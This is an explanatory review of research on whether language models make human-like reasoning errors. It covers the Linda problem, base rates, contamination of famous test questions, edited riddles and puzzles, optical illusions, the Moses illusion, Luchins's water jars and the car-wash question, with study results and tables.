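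The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to a later question, in which a man and a woman have both performed surgery and someone judges the man more likely to be a doctor. People's median ratings of this judgment for accuracy, intelligence, fairness and justice were 3 or 4 on scales from 1 to 7, while GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji see a contradiction, because the models had just used base rates. But the models' answers about nurses imply that both people must be doctors, so the judgment is inaccurate. The low fairness ratings may still reflect a reluctance to endorse statistical judgments about men and women, which would be a reason for setting aside a base rate other than resemblance to a stereotype.

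### Medical diagnosis

Doctors face the same problem as the people who judged Tom W. when a patient's symptoms are typical of a rare disease. Li and Rui warn that models which judge by resemblance could overlook how rare the disease is. Exam results don't show whether models make this mistake. According to *Counting Clues* (2025), a simple program can match a language model on diagnosis questions by counting how often each diagnosis appears together with the patient's findings in large collections of text. Association can therefore be enough to answer exam questions correctly, but it could fail in a clinic, because the amount of text about a disease may not reflect how many people have it.

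Wrong diagnoses also have causes unrelated to base rates. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested models that receive information about a patient in stages and decide when to submit a diagnosis. Many submitted too early. In cases where an early diagnosis was wrong, the models ranked the correct disease first 49 to 78 percent of the time once they were given enough evidence to identify it. In the cases they corrected, the models could recognise the disease but had stopped before they had the evidence. Neither result shows whether a model would change its diagnosis by the right amount if the same symptoms appeared in a population where the disease was ten times rarer.

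### What newer models can do

Later papers can overstate old results on base rates. *CogBias* (2026), a set of test questions about biases, cites Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi for the claim that GPT-4 neglects base rates and commits the conjunction fallacy about as often as people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's totals give little support to this claim, since only 4 percent of GPT-4's answers across their twelve tasks were human-like errors.

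*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test. In one part, a model had to identify a protein by running a series of experiments. The researchers invented the proteins, their properties and the experiments, so the models could not have learned about them in training, and gave every model the same starting probabilities. After each result, they compared the model's probabilities with those that Bayes's rule requires. Without extended reasoning, the models generally broke the rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers for which no exact formula exists.

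This is far harder than anything in the structured test of 2024, so the calculation itself is no longer an obstacle. But GPT-4o got the Jason question wrong even though it could do the calculation, since a single word was enough to make it calculate correctly. Models that reason before they answer may now do this without that word, but the protein test and the bingo cages can't confirm it because neither includes a stereotyped description. Adam's case is harder to predict because the prompt gives no base rate. If the model again overestimates the size of a small field because the description fits it, reasoning will not correct the answer.

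## How much do memorised test questions distort the results?

In April 2024, ChatGPT answered the Linda problem correctly in 98.5 percent of trials but a new problem of the same kind in only 42.6 percent. Textbooks and websites print the Linda problem with its answer, so a model can get it right by repeating text it was trained on. But other researchers have edited famous questions and found almost no change in scores. Some of the edits that did change scores also changed more than the question's familiarity.

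Contamination means that a test question or its published answer was in a model's training data. It can hide an error on an original question, because a model that would otherwise choose the feminist bank teller may repeat the published answer instead. It can also cause an error on an altered question if the model repeats a published answer that is no longer correct.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) produced such an error with the Linda problem in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They added a sentence to Linda's description saying that she is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The added sentence gives the answer, but OpenAI's o1 chose bank teller. Its explanation was that two things together can never be more probable than one of them, although neither option combined two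 things.

This is the opposite of the human mistake, because someone who judged by resemblance would have chosen the feminist and been right. So neither a wrong answer to an altered question nor a right answer to the original is enough to tell whether a model judges by representativeness. Fascendini and colleagues found that models that remembered a riddle better did better on the original and worse on the edited version.

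Learning from a published problem does not always distort the results. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing earlier text almost exactly, which typically works only when the wording is nearly the same. It warns against treating every correct recall as memorisation. A student who learned the conjunction rule from the Linda problem could apply it to other people and jobs. Researchers have to give a model new questions to find out whether it can do the same.

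### Linda and Mary

The April 2024 comparison comes from *Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (Peruchini and Teixeira, 2024). It used an invented character, Mary, a 22-year-old student of natural sciences who is a vegetarian, loves jogging and has three dogs. The chatbots had to say whether she was more likely to be a waitress or a waitress who is active in the environmental cause. In a longer version, they ranked eight statements. Peruchini and Teixeira ran each test 68 times on the free versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, with the options in random order.

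| Question | ChatGPT correct | Gemini correct | ChatGPT mentioned the rule or fallacy | Gemini mentioned the rule or fallacy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linda, two options | 98.5% | 92.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Mary, two options | 42.6% | 58.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Linda, eight options | 55.9% | 16.2% | 26.5% | 42.6% |
| Mary, eight options | 26.5% | 41.2% | 0% | 0% |

The chatbots mentioned the conjunction rule or the conjunction fallacy only when the question was about Linda, so they evidently associated the rule with her rather than with the problem's structure. But they sometimes recognised the problem and still got it wrong. In some answers, both chatbots committed the fallacy after naming it, and Gemini did worse on Linda than on Mary when there were eight options.

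Gemini scored lower on the short Mary question, but it chose the conjunction, the environmentalist waitress, in only about 9 percent of its answers. Another 32.4 percent were inconclusive, meaning that they were garbled or called the two options equally probable.

### A famous worked example

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested whether including the Linda problem in the prompt helps models answer other questions. They generated 500 new conjunction problems from sources such as news stories and lists of symptoms, with GPT-4 writing much of the text. Before each problem, they gave the model one worked example, either the Linda problem or a similar one about a man called Bob.

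Each of the 500 problems therefore produced a matched pair of answers. Pairs in which both answers were right, or both wrong, do not show which example helped more. Jiang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the discordant pairs, meaning those with one right and one wrong answer. If L is the number of problems that a model got right only after the Linda example, and B is the number it got right only after the Bob example, the size of the test statistic is

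z = (L − B) / √(L + B)

For GPT-4 Turbo, L was 110 and B was 13, so z = 97 / √123 = 8.7. If the choice of example made no difference, the 123 discordant pairs would split about evenly, and z would exceed 2 only about 2 percent of the time. The table shows the results for models that answered without being told to reason step by step. The last column is the difference between L and B divided by 500.

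| Model | Right only after Linda | Right only after Bob | Change in accuracy with Bob (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 | −53.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 | −47.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 241 | 33 | −41.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 162 | 9 | −30.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 164 | 18 | −29.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 | −19.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 | −16.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62 | 48 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 | +0.8 |

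The differences for Llama 2 70B and GPT-4o could be due to chance. When prompted to reason step by step, all nine models did significantly worse with Bob, so there was an effect in 16 of the 18 tests.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect to the name "Linda", but their two examples differ in much more than that. Bob is an environmentalist, and the options are that he works for a renewable energy company or that he does so and also belongs to an environmental group. Unlike Linda's job, his fits his description, so the Bob example is a less clear demonstration of how to ignore a stereotype.

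The right answer also comes first in the Linda example but second in the Bob example. In four of the five types of test problem, the template puts the right answer first. Unless Jiang and colleagues shuffled the options afterwards, a model that copied the position of the example's answer would have done better after the Linda example. The famous example helped most models more than this particular new one, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of fame.

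### Jev's answers to two conjunction questions

The most extreme contrast between an original and an edited question comes from Jev, the decision model that Imperatrice and colleagues tested in the autumn of 2026. Jev receives a question with a set of options and returns a probability for each option rather than writing text. Its choice is the option with the highest probability.

Both conjunction questions asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. In 500 responses to each, Jev always got the original right and the edited version wrong. On the edited version, Jev gave the correct option an average probability below 3 percent.

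Imperatrice and colleagues caution that this contrast does not establish that Jev had memorised the original. Differences in wording or difficulty could explain it, but answer order can't, because reversing the options never changed Jev's choice on either question. The paper does not print the edited question, so readers cannot judge whether its added detail was more tempting. The researchers also collected the two sets of responses in separate runs and could not rule out a change in the service between them. And 500 responses to one prompt measure how consistently Jev answers that prompt, so the comparison covers only two questions.

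The researchers then wrote 30 new scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54 percent of the 15,000 responses. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. Here, the order of the options affected its accuracy, which was 40 percent when the conjunction came first and 52 percent when it came second. In two scenarios, reversing the options moved its accuracy from 0 to 100 percent.

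These results weaken the case for memorisation, because Jev answered many new conjunction questions perfectly. If two of the 30 scenarios are drawn at random, the chance that Jev always gets the first right and always gets the second wrong is (11/30) × (9/29), or about 11 percent. So a contrast as stark as the one between the original and edited questions could arise fairly easily without any memory of the original. Memorisation is still a plausible explanation because the Linda problem circulates so widely, but the experiment does not distinguish it from ordinary variation between questions.

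Jev also did well on edited versions of other famous problems. Imperatrice and colleagues adapted three verbal puzzles from tests of cognitive reflection, which consist of short questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Jev solved all three every time, as it had with the originals.

### New names and new questions

The simplest remedy for contamination is to change the names and numbers in a published question. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* for tests of cognitive reflection, base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy. In one puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the solver must say when it covered half the lake. They changed 48 days to 24, which changes the answer from 47 to 23. In another question, about a man drawn from a group of 995 nurses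 and 5 doctors, they changed his name from John to "Mr. WERITO".

GPT-4o scored 88 percent on both the original and the modified questions. Of the eight models, three had the same score on both versions, four lost about 6 percentage points and one gained about 12. Zhou and colleagues concluded that contamination did not significantly affect their results. But their tests could have missed a moderate effect, because they seem to have been small. All the scores are multiples of 1/17, which suggests that the tests had 17 questions in total and that no model's score changed by more than two questions.

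The edits show that GPT-4o wasn't simply repeating stored answers, at least where the numbers had changed. They cannot rule out that it recognised the puzzle and recalled the method, because subtracting one day from the total works for any number of days. Renaming Linda has the same limitation, since a model could still recognise the problem from the description of a single, outspoken philosophy graduate and the question of whether she is a bank teller.

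Changing a name can also affect a model's answer for reasons other than memorisation. Jiang and colleagues wrote 100 conjunction problems about celebrities and then gave each celebrity an ordinary name, so that a question about Taylor Swift's next tour became one about Lauren's. In the detailed results, the models did significantly better with the ordinary name in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompt, although the paper's text reports an effect throughout. In those 19, what the models knew about the celebrity probably made them more likely to choose the option with the added detail.

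Newly generated questions are a stronger remedy because there is no published answer for a model to reproduce. Jiang and colleagues used 400 of them to test whether the added detail has to fit the description. They compared each question with a version in which GPT-4 had replaced the fitting detail with an irrelevant one. For example, a community leader who cares about his cultural heritage joined cultural preservation organisations in the original question and learned to play the ukulele in the altered one.

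When GPT-4o answered directly, it got 360 of the 400 questions right only when the detail was irrelevant, and 5 right only when the detail was fitting. It therefore made the error on at least 90 percent of the questions with a fitting detail, which contamination can't explain. The other models followed the same pattern when they answered directly.

This result is evidence that models, like people, make more conjunction errors when the added detail fits, and it is much better evidence than the café question. Random noise might produce some of the difference, since a fitting detail lowers a statement's probability less than an irrelevant one, but noise alone should not make a model wrong nine times out of ten. Some of the irrelevant details may have been so odd that any reader would reject them, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how well each one fitted. After seeing three worked examples,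 GPT-4o made almost no errors on either version, so it could apply the rule.

The effect of contamination is hard to measure with generated questions, because if a model does worse on them than on the Linda problem, the new questions may just be harder, as with Jev. Comparing one famous question with many new ones doesn't solve this, because the famous one may be unusually easy or hard.

### Asking a model to complete the original

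Researchers can also test whether a model has memorised a published question. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality and values. They removed the most informative word from each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to supply it. GPT-5 was right 79 percent of the time, and the models averaged 39 percent.

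They also gave the models only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, and measured how similar their output was to the real item. The average similarity was 0.31, compared with 0.32 for a generic definition of the trait the item measures. The average model therefore showed no sign of remembering the wording, although GPT-5 reached 0.56.

The missing-word test is harder to interpret because a model may guess the word correctly without having seen the sentence. Han and colleagues would need a model that had not been trained on the questionnaires to measure how often this happens, but none was available. They used the lowest-scoring models as a rough baseline instead. They did not test problems like Linda's, although the same method would work for them.

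A guessing test can show that a model has probably memorised a question, but not how much the model relies on that memory to answer it. Measuring that requires comparing its answers to the original and reworded questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used a similar guessing test on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and flagged an average of 72.5 percent of the sampled questions as memorised across six leading models. Rewording the questions lowered average accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, with the largest drops in law and ethics. DeepSeek's R1 lost very little accuracy, although the test flagged as many as 86 percent of science and mathematics questions as memorised by it. However, its accuracy on the original wording was already low, so it had less to lose.

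### Changing the wording and changing the meaning

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains a more informative comparison, which uses two kinds of edit. One changes a few words so that the correct answer changes, and the other rewords the question but keeps its meaning. A model that works out the answer should get both versions right, whereas a model that recalls the original will tend to give the old answer after the first edit and may fail after the second.

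Malek and colleagues made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious, then rewrote 64 of the edited puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. In one puzzle, chameleons that change colour when they meet became football fans who change teams. All nine models tested did better in the unfamiliar setting, whereas models that could not follow the logic should have failed in both. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33 to 52 percent, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 75 to 80 percent.

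This result supports the idea that familiar wording creates errors, but the way Malek and colleagues chose the puzzles exaggerates the size of the effect. They told the puzzle writers to check that large models still got each edited puzzle wrong, and to try another edit if the models solved it. But they kept a rewritten version only if the model that wrote it could solve it.

*MemoReason* (2026) applied the same logic to questions about documents, replacing the names in each document with fictitious ones. This changed some of the correct answers and left others the same. All nine models did significantly worse on the questions whose answers had changed, but only three did significantly worse on the others. If the unfamiliar names had only made the documents harder to read, scores should have fallen on both kinds of question. On arithmetic questions, the six models with a significant drop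 lost a moderate 5 to 7 percentage points.

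## What happens when a familiar riddle is altered?

Language models solve well-known riddles better than people do, but most do worse than people when a small edit removes the trick. Fascendini and colleagues at Princeton University reported this in June 2026. Nine models averaged 84.9 percent correct on genuine riddles and 50.7 percent on edited ones, while 100 people averaged 50.5 and 80.5 percent.

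### The riddle experiment

The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer would be correct. Their paper uses the cowboy who arrives on Friday as its example, but the models and participants saw a version in which he rides into town on Sunday and stays one night. In the unedited riddle he rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, the day after Sunday. Another riddle asks what has keys but can't open locks (a piano). The edited version asks what has keys and can open locks, and "a locksmith" is a correct answer.

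Each model answered all 60 questions ten times, in separate sessions, and gave a one-sentence explanation each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers, and it agreed closely with a human coder who marked 240 of them independently. Each human participant saw three genuine riddles and three edited ones in random order, and wrote their answers on paper with no time limit.

The last column of the table shows how many of the 30 genuine riddles each model could recite almost word for word after reading the opening.

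| | Genuine riddles correct | Edited riddles correct | Genuine riddles recited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
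| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

All nine models did worse on the edited riddles, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on them than people did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the genuine riddles but lowest on the edited ones, 23 points below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

When models got an edited riddle wrong, the answer came from a trick reading 90.8 percent of the time. Counting right answers as well, models gave a trick reading to 49.7 percent of the edited riddles and people to 11.6 percent. People tended to make the opposite mistake, taking the question literally in 57.6 percent of their wrong answers to genuine riddles. In the rest, they looked for a trick but didn't find one that worked.

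Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but some riddles had other valid answers, so they accepted those too. For the edited cowboy riddle, for example, they accepted the trick reading that the horse is called Sunday and the man left on a Monday. The change most raised the scores of people on the genuine riddles, who would have scored 36.7 percent under the original plan. Under both ways of marking, models did better on the genuine riddles and people did better on the edited ones.

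### Did the models remember the riddles?

To test the models' memory, the researchers gave them the first 40 percent of each genuine riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. All nine models could finish the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo. There were other riddles that no model could finish. Models that recited more riddles also tended to solve more of the genuine ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

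The researchers then measured how closely each model's continuation of each riddle matched the real text, and compared this with its answers. When the match was one standard deviation closer, the odds of solving the original riddle were 1.43 times as high, but the odds of solving the edited version were 0.76 times as high. That would lower a 50 percent chance of solving the edited riddle to 43 percent.

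That effect is real but much smaller than the 34-point gap between genuine and edited riddles. This may be because a model can learn a riddle's solution without being able to recite its wording. Another possible reason is that models have learned to treat anything that looks like a riddle as having a trick, whether or not they learned the original. Llama 3.3 70B could recite only a tenth of the riddles and still got half of the edited ones wrong, which fits either explanation. The experiment does not distinguish between them, and the researchers say they have not identified which features of a riddle trigger the error.

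A model that has memorized the original riddles can still answer the edited ones correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got 86 percent of the edited ones right, compared with 34.6 percent for Claude.

### Limits of the comparison with people

No model used an extended reasoning mode, so the scores are for quick answers. Some of the edited riddles also have debatable answers. One says "Railroad Crossing, look out for the cars" and asks, "Can you spell that without any T's?" The answer key says no, because the word "that" contains a T, which relies on the same wordplay as the genuine riddle. But a reader who takes "that" to mean "railroad crossing" could correctly say yes.

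The participants came from a university's volunteer pool and may be better than most people at questions like these. They also saw both kinds of riddle in one sitting, which could have alerted them that some had no trick, whereas the models saw each question separately.

A more serious problem is that the experiment compares models that knew many of the riddles with people who mostly did not. Fascendini and colleagues left out eight answers because the participant had seen the riddle before, but they could not do the same for the models. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also say "the horse" before noticing the word "Monday".

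### The surgeon who is the boy's father

Another riddle that is often altered is about a boy who is hurt in a car accident with his father. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate, saying, "He is my son." The surgeon is his mother, and the riddle works because many people assume that a surgeon is a man.

Shelly Soffer and colleagues edited the riddle to say outright that the surgeon was the boy's father. According to a July 2025 announcement by the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about whether language models have minds, describes models giving the same answer to versions that name the mother as the parent at the start, or that stress that the surgeon is male.

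If the models relied on representativeness, they would judge by resemblance to a typical surgeon and correctly say that the surgeon in the edited riddle was a man. Instead, they give the answer that goes against the stereotype because the published solution to the original riddle does. OpenAI's o1 made a similar mistake when it applied the lesson of the Linda problem to a question where it was not relevant.

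Soffer and colleagues also edited a standard medical ethics case in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the edited version, the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal. Mount Sinai's announcement does not report how many models made either mistake or how often, so these results show that the error can occur in a medical setting but not how common it is.

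### Logic puzzles with the difficulty removed

Larger collections of edited puzzles give a better idea of how often models fall back on a known solution. Malek and colleagues tested ten models on the original and simplified versions of their 97 puzzles. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Original puzzles correct | Simplified puzzles correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
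| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Many of the errors came from reusing material from the original puzzle. Four people checked each model's solutions for such material and found it in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions to the simplified puzzles, including 63 of the 78 wrong ones. In 31 cases, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer by repeating the original solution almost exactly.

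Correct answers sometimes contained material from the original riddle too, which a researcher who marked only final answers would miss. The original chameleon puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some algebra. The edit changes 13 to 15, so there are as many purple chameleons as yellow ones. If each purple one meets a yellow one, they all turn maroon. o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the algebra from the original proof and never mentioned the obvious pairing.

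*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variations of them. The researchers describe the models' accuracy on the originals as near-perfect. On the variations, o3 scored highest, at 59.7 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4 percent, while GPT-4o scored 29.5 percent. The researchers write that models do much worse than people, but they give no human score.

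Some of these errors are clear. In one variation, a man needs exactly four litres of water to escape, and one of his jugs already holds four litres. He needs no pours, but one answer gave a single pour. Whether other answers count as errors depends on how charitably one reads the question. In a well-known puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the variation, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so none can collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4, but one of them explained that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". It had noticed the odd wording and treated it as a slip, which is reasonable when a sentence makes little sense. An answer that matches the original puzzle therefore doesn't always mean that the model overlooked the change.

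### Pictures that only look like illusions

The same thing happens with images. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) includes a version in which one line really is much longer than the other, along with similarly altered versions of nine other illusions. One of these replaces a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck.

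Ullman showed the pictures to eight models that can process images. The three leading ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they did so for all or nearly all. This second result is weaker evidence of the error, because the prompt was misleading and a model could have been relying on the user's description. The other five models were less likely to report illusions, but they were also unreliable on simple pictures, so they were not clearly better.

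The leading models also reported illusions in some of the simple pictures that Ullman included as a check and did not intend to resemble any illusion. This suggests that the models broadly respond to such questions as if they involved a trick. A stored answer to one famous image would not explain these errors as easily.

Ullman did not test people, because he considered the right answers obvious. He argues that the mistake is not human-like. He grants that someone who knows the illusions might glance at an altered one and say the two squares are equally bright, but he expects that person to see the difference on a closer look.

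### Moses and the ark

People miss altered details in familiar text. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. *Deflating Deflationism* suggests that models fail on the edited surgeon riddle for broadly the same reason, which is that the question calls up a learned answer too quickly.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the human evidence on the "Moses illusion". In the first experiments, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be faulty. Participants still gave the "Moses" answer to 52.3 percent of the faulty questions, despite knowing the relevant facts. The figure fell to 26.5 percent when participants instead judged whether statements that began with the wrong name were true. The error also depends on how closely the wrong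 name is related to the right one. Using Nixon's name in the question about the ark eliminated the illusion.

Perhaps participants notice the mistake and politely answer the question that the experimenter seems to have meant. This is like the model's reading of the ant puzzle and Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation of the Linda problem. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the idea by offering "can't say" as one of four answers, so that participants could be cooperative and still reject the question. Their 98 participants gave the "Moses" answer to 49 percent of 20 faulty questions. Paying people for correct answers in later experiments reduced the error only slightly.

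Ignorance may explain some of that 49 percent. When Speckmann and Unkelbach asked a separate group for the missing names and facts, only about 70 percent of the answers were right. But ignorance can't explain the effect of changing Moses to Nixon, because a participant who doesn't know who built the ark has no more reason to reject Nixon than Moses.

The Moses illusion resembles the riddle error because people miss a small change and answer the familiar question instead of the one on the page. It also shows that the error can occur without a judgment about probability or about a typical member of a category. Unlike the edited cowboy riddle, which can be answered from the text alone, the Moses question has no correct number as its answer, so the person has to reject it.

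### Luchins's water jars

Abraham Luchins's experiments of 1942 add something that the Moses illusion lacks, because Luchins gave people the habit that later misled them. His participants had to measure out an amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness that used the same task, lists problems adapted from his. In one of them the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

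127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

The next several problems can be solved the same way. The problem after those has jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does the much simpler 23 − 3. A later problem has jars of 14, 39 and 8 units and a goal of 6. The practised method gives 9, so only the simple one (14 − 8) works.

Participants who had practised the long method tended to keep using it when a shorter one was available, and some could not solve the problem that required the shorter one. An anonymous web page, *The Einstellung Effect*, puts the failure rate on that problem at 64 percent with practice and 5 percent without, though given the source these figures are only a rough guide. *Einstellung* is the German word for a mental set, a readiness to solve problems in one particular way. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung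 Effect* (2022), more than half of the participants found the short method when Luchins told them, "Don't be blind."

This matches the edited riddles more closely in two ways. First, practice causes the human error, and Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that more practice makes it worse. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to fail on the edited version. Second, the old solution keeps interfering while people look for a new one. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a study of attention that reviews this research, describes people who thought aloud and kept starting with the wrong jar. This looks much like o1's use of the old algebra on the new chameleon puzzle.

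Models also do somewhat better when warned. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave five smaller models a prompt that told them to read the puzzle twice, avoid memorised solutions and check their answers. Accuracy on the variations rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The prompt contained several instructions, so the improvement may have come from the checking rather than the warning.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) looked directly for Luchins's effect in three models, but its evidence is weak. Worked examples in the prompt made the models more accurate on mathematical problems without changing the number of steps they took. The paper concludes that the models show mental sets because they needed more than one step where people need only one. But a mental set means keeping a practised method when a simpler one is available, and taking several steps could just be a careful way to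 get a better answer.

Each of the two human errors fits only some cases. A model that answers "the horse" because it knows the cowboy riddle resembles someone who overlooks the wrong name in the Moses question, since both retrieve one particular answer. A model that expects a trick in any riddle-like question, or an illusion in any simple drawing, resembles someone who has practised the long method on many different water-jar problems. Both errors are better matches than representativeness, which makes the wrong prediction for the surgeon riddle and barely applies to the cowboy riddle.

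The two comparisons also suggest experiments that these studies did not include. If models overlook edits as people overlook Moses, they should miss an edit more often when the new word is close in meaning to the original. Another experiment could have people memorize the 30 genuine riddles before answering the edited ones. If they then failed, prior knowledge would explain much of the difference between people and models in the Princeton experiment.

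## Why do models advise walking to the car wash?

Language models recommend walking because the car wash is close. The errand requires the car, which makes them less likely to recommend walking, but usually not enough to change the answer. Li and colleagues found this by varying the distance in the question. They also found the opposite mistake, in which a model applies a requirement that is not relevant.

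### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

The question comes from a February 2026 post on the social network Mastodon. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), the user who posted it asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four recommended walking.

Later that month, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models and had each choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). On a single run, 11 models correctly chose to drive. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times, 5 models were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. The usual reason for walking was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

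Some models chose correctly without taking into account that the car had to be at the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it repeated this argument but chose "walk" every time.

Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, gave the same question and two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent said "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better than that in their ten runs. But the human figure is the share of people who answered correctly, whereas each model's figure is the share of its own runs that were correct. GPT-5, for example, was right seven times out of ten, so it gave both answers to the same prompt. The people did not explain their choices, so those who said "walk" may have overlooked the car, answered carelessly or assumed that the car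 was already there.

Wunderlich ran the test for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, and the article promotes Opper's tools as a partial remedy. Opper has published the data from every run, so others can check the counts.

The original question is now a poor test of new models. In Opper's *I need to wash my car*, a small mid-2026 poll with one answer per model, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly recommended driving, while Grok 4.3 recommended walking. The three correct models may have learned the answer during training. IBM scientist Marina Danilevsky argues in IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the question stopped working as a test once people had discussed it on Reddit.

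Models from the first half of 2026 still failed on less familiar questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests involving plans that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests included numbers that could lead a model to do a calculation instead of noticing the problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and rejected the plan in 54.8 percent of cases. Models did so less often when a request contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues kept requests that had already caused a strong model to fail, so these rates do not show how often the mistake occurs in everyday use.

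### What happens when the distance changes

Li and colleagues ran seven models on their own computers, which let them calculate the score log P(walk) − log P(drive). A positive score means the model favours walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, every model except OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favoured walking in all six wordings of the question.

They then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about going out for coffee at the same distances, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving makes sense if it is far. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, and its scores would form a flat line below zero.

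Every model's car-wash score fell with distance rather than staying flat. The scores followed much the same curve as the coffee scores but started lower, and the correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97. On average, the need for the car lowered the score by between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. Even a reduction of 2.0 divides the odds of walking by about 7, so the errand clearly affected the models' answers. But at short distances their preference for walking was stronger, and the six models that got the question wrong switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

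The table gives invented scores for a model in which the need for the car lowers the score by 2.5 at every distance.

| Distance | Score for coffee | Score for the car wash | Probability of "walk" for the car wash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 m | +6.0 | +3.5 | 97% |
| 1 km | +3.0 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 3 km | 0.0 | −2.5 | 8% |
| 10 km | −3.0 | −5.5 | 0.4% |

This model gives the need for the car the same weight in every row, but it gets the first two rows wrong. Suppose another model has a weaker preference for walking and scores only +1.0 for coffee at 100 metres. The same reduction brings its car-wash score to −1.5, so it correctly recommends driving, even though it gives the need for the car the same weight as the first model.

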